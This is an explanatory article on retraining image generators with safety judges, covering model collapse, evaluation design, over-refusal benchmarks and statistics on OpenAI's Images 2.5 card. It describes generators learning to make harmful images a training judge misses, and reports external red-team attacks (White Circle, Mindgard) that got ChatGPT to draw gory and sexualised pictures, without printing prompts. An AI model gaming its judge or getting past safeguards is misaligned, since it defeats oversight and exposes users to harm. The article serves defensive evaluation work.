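If a single reward leads to collapse, using several may prevent it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which a random draw decides which of two rewards governs each choice. Reward $r_1$ applies with probability $q$ and $r_2$ the rest of the time, so for large $K$

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

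The denominators preserve variety. If the images that score well on $r_1$ become rare, $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]$ falls, and the remaining ones get a larger boost. If the two rewards give high scores to clearly different images, and the share of all other images keeps shrinking, the model settles on a mixture in which about a fraction $q$ of the images score well on the first reward and the rest score well on the second. The team proves that in the ideal case this mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise.

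The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. Each reward favoured one class of object, and the team used entropy to measure how evenly the model's images were spread over the ten classes. The last column shows how many equally common classes would give the same entropy.

| Number of rewards | FID | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
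| 3 | 64.2 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because rewarding five classes keeps more classes in the output than rewarding one. When two rewards had unequal weights, the output was also less diverse than in the theory's ideal case. At $q=0.3$, a 30–70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of about 0.61, but the measured value was 0.04, so the less-favoured class had almost disappeared. The theory allows for this if the rewards overlap enough, but a developer can't assume that a preference with a 30% weight will keep 30% of the images.

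A test with three general measures of image quality is more convincing because none of them is tied to a class. After 25 rounds, the FID was 60 to 72 with one measure, 52 to 58 with two, and about 44 with all three.

Alternating between judges is risky for safety. If a safety judge selects half the training images and an attractiveness score is used to select the rest, the second half gets no safety check. A fair compromise makes sense between people who like photographs and people who like paintings, but not between people who want graphic violence excluded and a score that happens to favour it. The safety judge should check every image, and the developer can then vary the other preferences used to choose among those that pass.

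### Models that train on one another's images

Developers also train on images from other companies' generators, so one judge's decisions may affect models that its owner doesn't control. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies groups of models that train on their own real data and on one another's outputs, but no judge selects the images.

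In one theoretical analysis of models that train on each other's data, stability depends on how strongly each model amplifies errors in its training data and on how much data passes between the models. If an error grows as it passes from one model to another and back to the first, the theory no longer guarantees that the group will become stable.

The models also become more alike. In the simplest case, where data flows equally in both directions and the models learn perfectly,

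$$D_{\text{out}}\le\frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

Here $D_{\text{data}}$ measures how much the models' real datasets differ and $D_{\text{out}}$ how much their outputs differ, $\lambda$ is the ratio of generated to real data, and $\mu_2$ is larger when the models are more closely connected. Suppose four models each train on half real data and half generated data, with the generated data drawn equally from all four. Then $\lambda$ and $\mu_2$ are both 1, and the variance between the models' outputs is at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets.

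The team tested four generators on CIFAR-10, connected in several patterns. More generated data lowered image quality in every pattern. When the generators had different real data, more generated data and denser connections generally made their outputs more alike. Generators that trained only on their own outputs didn't become more alike, but the team attributes their differences to instability rather than useful variety.

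These results suggest a risk for safety loops, although the study didn't test it. If one company's judge rejects too many pictures of some group, the company's generator will draw that group less often, and other companies that train on its images may inherit the imbalance. Harmful content that the judge misses could spread the same way. A company that filters outside images with its own judge can catch some of that content, but only if its judge makes different mistakes.

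### What has been tested with safety judges

The theorems about preferences apply to any reward that meets their assumptions, including a safety score. But most of the experiments used rewards such as the probability that an image shows an aeroplane, or the attractiveness of a picture. Safety scores differ from these because harmful images are usually rare and the most serious harm may be the kind the judge can't recognise.

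Falahati and colleagues ran one text-based test with a safety classifier. They retrained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds on selected samples of its own writing. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, supplied the safety reward, and another model scored helpfulness. Selecting for only one of these qualities made the answers worse on the other. Alternating between the two kept both scores competitive and preserved more variety, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single reward. But Llama Guard also measured the final safety, so the results leave out any unsafe text that it can't detect.

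Among image experiments, D3PO and the codebook method come closest to testing repeated selection by a judge. The selection formula predicts a plateau once the judge has removed most of what it can detect, and the codebook method reached a plateau after about three rounds. The match is only suggestive, because that method edits the codebook instead of retraining on accepted pictures. Neither experiment reports how the share of harmful pictures that the judge misses changed between rounds.

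## Testing each round and deciding when to stop

After each round, the developer needs to check whether the generator has become less harmful and what else has changed. The training judge's scores aren't enough to show this, because they leave out any harm the judge misses. The test also needs other judges, prompts not used in training, and human reviewers.

Each round's test should compare the new model with both the previous one and the original. All three should generate images from the same prompts at the same settings, with filters and prompt rewriting switched off. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares the safety of different kinds of generator this way, disabling all external safeguards and generating ten images per prompt. The developer should then repeat the test with the safeguards on, because that is the system people will use.

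### A second judge and a blind human sample

The second judge must not have supplied labels, rewards or guidance during training. If harm falls sharply in the training judge's scores but hardly at all in the second judge's, the generator may have learned to make harmful images that the training judge misses.

But false alarms can produce a similar gap. Suppose the share of harmful images falls from 10% to 2%, and the second judge catches 90% of harmful images but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its flag rate falls from 13.5% to 6.7%, so an 80% reduction looks like about 50%. People have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

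A general-purpose safety classifier may be nearly useless for some kinds of harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied images that are harmful because of what someone can do with them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. It tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful. The best detector, Shieldstral, found 44%, and the worst, LlavaGuard, found 1.6%.

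Breaking the judgement into smaller questions helped models find more of the harmful images. The team had a model check separately for relevant content, real harm, visual support for that harm, and any context that made the image harmless. GPT-5.4 found 90.8% of the harmful images this way, compared with 62.6% when it made one overall judgement. Neither approach flagged any of the 200 harmless controls. But the questions follow the categories the team used to write the benchmark, so they may work less well on other images.

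For the human sample, reviewers should see images from all three models in random order, without knowing which model drew an image or how any judge scored it. The sample must include images that the judges passed. If $w_f$ and $w_p$ are the shares of all images that the training judge flagged and passed, and $q_f$ and $q_p$ are the shares of each that reviewers find harmful, the estimated harm rate is

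$$h = w_f q_f + w_p q_p$$

Suppose the judge flags 2% of a model's images, and reviewers find harm in 60% of the flagged images and in 6 of 1,500 images that passed (0.4%). The estimated harm rate across all images is then about 1.6%. In the next round the judge flags only 1%, and reviewers again find 60% of the flagged images harmful, but they also find harm in 12 of 1,500 images that passed (0.8%). The flag rate has halved, while the estimated harm rate has fallen only to about 1.4%. The rise from 6 to 12 could easily be chance, so the developer should have more of the passed images labelled before deciding what to do.

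### Fixed prompts, new prompts and benchmarks

Using the same prompts in every round makes the results comparable, because any change comes from the model or from chance in sampling. But if the developer studies the failures and adds similar prompts to the training data, the score on the fixed set will improve even if the generator is no safer on other prompts. Each round should therefore also include new prompts written to the same specification. If harmful outputs become less common on the fixed prompts but not on the new ones, the correction hasn't generalised.

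New prompts also reflect changes in what people ask for. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) describes ECHO, a benchmark that draws on social media posts about GPT-4o's image generator. It includes uses that earlier benchmarks missed. ECHO isn't a safety test, and its creators removed posts that a safety classifier flagged, but a developer could collect new safety prompts in a similar way.

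Public benchmarks can test for harms that the developer hasn't thought of. FVH-Bench has 669 prompts, and the 11 generators that Zhu and colleagues tested refused only 2.45% of them on average. Three vision-language models scored how fully each image fulfilled the harmful request. On 300 images, their scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.89 to 0.94).

These scores have limits. The judges received the prompt and a label for the intended harm, so they knew what to look for, which a judge in ordinary use wouldn't. Zhu and colleagues also note that their prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests, and that they measured how useful an image appeared for causing harm, not any harm it caused.

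A single safety rate can also hide differences in behaviour. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, 52% of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe on the T2ISafety benchmark, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter risky prompts and draw something milder, while Seedream tended either to block a request or, when its filters failed, to produce a highly toxic image. A developer should therefore record the severity of failures as well as their number.

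### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A generator or filter can reduce harm by refusing too much. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. One of the harmless prompts asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The table shows average results on 1,800 of the harmless prompts and all of the harmful ones. A safe outcome is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless.

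| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Across systems and types of harm, safer handling of harmful prompts was correlated with more refusals of harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but DALL·E 3's API did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both measures, so some systems could improve on one without getting worse on the other. In the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused a larger share of harmless prompts (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%).

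The models are now old, but the prompts are still useful. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote them, and the team kept those that a third model often refused, so the refusal rates will be higher than in ordinary use. Some refusals may also have been reasonable, since on average 5% to 11% of the supposedly harmless prompts led to images that the vision-language models classified as harmful.

A bigger problem for a feedback loop is that OVERT counts refusals, but a fine-tuned generator usually doesn't refuse. It may instead respond to a request for a breast-cancer leaflet with a picture of a smiling doctor. The developer should therefore have blinded reviewers check whether each picture shows what the prompt asked for. Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they rewrote prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%,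 but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

### Quality, variety and balance

The developer can track general quality with FID on a fixed set of everyday captions, and separately test skills such as rendering legible text. Measuring how far each image is from its nearest neighbour among the other outputs can reveal a loss of variety, and measuring how far it is from the nearest training image can reveal copying.

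To check demographic balance, reviewers record the apparent age, sex and skin tone of people in pictures generated from neutral prompts, such as occupation names. They need an "unclear" option, and the developer should track how often reviewers choose it.

These counts need large samples. In the earlier example of unequal acceptance rates, one group's share fell from 50% to 47% in one round. The developer would need more than 4,000 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. After five rounds the share had fallen to 36%, and about 200 pictures from each model would be enough to detect the difference from the original. Slow drift is therefore much easier to notice when the developer compares the new model with the original rather than with the previous round's model.

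### When to stop and when to go back

Stopping means keeping the current model and running no more rounds. Going back means restoring the last model that passed every test, so the developer should save the weights from each round. The developer should also write down the limits in this table before the first round, or they will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

| Test | Failure it reveals | Result that should end the loop |
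|---|---|---|
| Judge not used in training | Harm that the training judge misses | Stop if its harm rate levels off while the training judge's keeps falling. Go back if it rises. |
| Blind human sample | Harm that both judges miss | Go back and retrain the judge if harm among passed images rises. |
| Fixed prompts | Return of harm that an earlier round had reduced | Go back if harm rises in any category. |
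| New prompts | A correction that works only on familiar prompts | Stop if harm falls only on the fixed set, and widen the training prompts. |
| Harmless prompts that sound risky | Loss of acceptable pictures | Go back if refusals and wrong pictures exceed the limit. |
| Quality and variety | Collapse, copying or loss of a skill | Go back if any measure is worse than the original's by more than the limit. |
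| Demographic balance | Bias that grows from round to round | Go back and correct the judge if a group's share moves too far from the original. |

The loop should also stop when it reaches its target, or when another round does not measurably reduce harm. The codebook method gained almost nothing after its third round, and each further round risks damage.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If nothing is wrong and each round has a 5% chance of failing one of these tests by accident, the chance of at least one failure in ten rounds is about 40%. After a borderline failure, it is sensible to pause and repeat the test on a fresh sample. For the most serious categories, one confirmed harmful image may justify going back at once.

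If the developer chooses the round with the best score, that score will overstate the model's performance, because some of its lead will be due to luck. To avoid this, the developer should keep one set of prompts unused until the loop has ended and report the chosen model's result on that set.

### What OpenAI's Images 2.5 card measures

OpenAI published its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. It covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and uses Images 2.0 as the baseline. The company wrote prompts meant to produce violations and recorded how each attempt ended.

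| Prompts | System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| All | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |

These figures are for the generator and its safeguards together. A language model checks the request before it reaches the generator, and a safety model then checks the inputs and the finished image. Any of these can stop an unsafe picture, and the card doesn't show how much each contributes.

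Suppose OpenAI had fine-tuned Sunburst so that half of the sexual prompts would produce a clothed figure. If the first check still refused those requests, the generator would never receive them, and the measured results wouldn't change. A stricter check could also reduce the unsafe share without a change to the generator. The rise in safe images across all prompts is statistically significant for both models, but it could come from a safer generator or from a filter that refuses fewer acceptable requests.

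Safeguards can greatly affect how often an image generator refuses harmless prompts. On OVERT, DALL·E 3 refused far more of these prompts through ChatGPT than through the API, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that a stricter filtering policy is the reason.

The Images 2.0 card came closer to measuring the generator because it reported the share of generated images that broke the policy separately from the share that the checks caught. A developer could find out whether the generator has changed by testing the old and new versions behind identical safeguards, or with none. The Images 2.5 card also has no test on harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the newer system blocks too much.

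OpenAI limits its findings to this fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested. The September results don't carry over to Images 2.6, which the company released in November 2026 and which has a separate card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

### How much a few failures can tell

The card gives percentages without counts, but the three unsafe rates for sexual prompts fit one, two and four failures in 193 prompts. The safe and blocked shares fit the same total. If that inference is right, these are the 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the prompts are a random sample of similar ones:

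| System | Failures in 193 prompts | Unsafe rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 1 | 0.52% | 0.01% to 2.9% |
| Flare | 2 | 1.04% | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| Images 2.0 | 4 | 2.07% | 0.6% to 5.2% |

Sunburst's measured failure rate is about a quarter of the baseline's, but with only one failure in 193, its true rate could be near 3%, higher than the baseline's measured rate.

OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which suits a fixed set of prompts because it ignores those on which both systems passed or both failed. It counts the prompts on which only the old system failed ($b$) and those on which only the new one failed ($c$). If the systems are equally safe, each of these $b+c$ prompts is equally likely to be a failure of the old system or the new one.

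With only four baseline failures, the test couldn't have shown an improvement. Even if a new system had no failures, $b$ would be 4 and $c$ would be 0, and the chance of a split that uneven is $2\times(1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. To reach the 5% level, the new system would have to avoid at least six of the old system's failures.

The systems showed no significant difference in unsafe images shown, but they may still differ in safety. For requests about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the unsafe share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare. OpenAI describes such regressions as minor and not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real increase.

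A result of zero needs the same care. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 prompts, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Both new systems scored 0.00% on extremism, but that test may have been small, since the baseline's 2.56% would be one failure in 39 prompts. If there were only 39 prompts, the true rate for the new systems could still be about 7%. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Ten images from each of 300 prompts would be weaker evidence, because images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

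### Why fixed and fresh tests can disagree

EURweb reports that White Circle, a security company, found that newer models had higher failure rates than their predecessors. The reported rate rose from 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and from 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1.

OpenAI's card and this result can both be right. A fixed test averages over a list of requests, while an attacker searches for the weakest point and concentrates on it. An update can fix most known failures and introduce a new one that no prompt on the list covers. The two tests may also use different definitions of a violation or run the model behind different safeguards.

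A more capable generator may also be better at carrying out harmful requests. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that multimodal language models, which understand prompts better, tended to produce more unsafe images than diffusion models, partly because diffusion models often misread abstract prompts and drew corrupted pictures. In FVH-Bench, the generators that followed prompts most closely also carried out harmful requests most fully, with a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is expected because every prompt asked for something harmful, so following it faithfully meant producing a harmful picture.

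When the tests disagree, the developer shouldn't average their results. The fixed test shows whether known problems have returned, and a confirmed failure on a fresh attack is a real weakness whatever the fixed test's score. Neither test measures how often the generator produces harmful content in ordinary use, so the developer needs a random sample of real requests for that.

### User reports and offline review

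Some failures will appear only after release. OpenAI's users create 4 billion images each week. If one in a million of those were harmful and reached the user, that would be about 4,000 a week, and reviewers who checked 10,000 random images would probably find none of them.

User reports can help find some of these if somebody acts on them. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC account published by MyJoyOnline, describes how Mindgard, a British security company, told OpenAI in May 2026 about a prompt that led ChatGPT to draw gory and sexualised pictures, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard said that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. A correction should therefore cover that kind of picture in general, and the developer should test it on many rewordings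 of the reported prompt.

User reports don't reflect everything that goes wrong. Someone who wanted a harmful image won't complain about getting one, and few users will notice that a group of people appears less often in the images. The number of reports may also rise because more people use the product. Complaints about blocked images are useful too, because they show where the judge is too strict.

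Offline review means checking requests and images after the system has responded. Nobody is waiting for the result, so the developer can use a slower and more accurate judge than the live one. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines advanced reasoning models with human reviewers, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. A developer can use the same combination of models and reviewers to find harmful images that the live judge passed.

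Each confirmed failure should lead to a specific change before the next round. If reviewers can't agree whether the image breaks the policy, the specification needs a clearer rule. If the rule is clear but the judge passed the image, the developer should have people label that image and others like it, then retrain the judge on them. Suspected child sexual abuse material has to go through the legal reporting process instead.

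The developer can then write new prompts related to the failure, train the generator on some of them and keep the rest for testing. All rewordings of one reported prompt belong in the same set, or the next test will mostly measure whether the generator has memorized that prompt.
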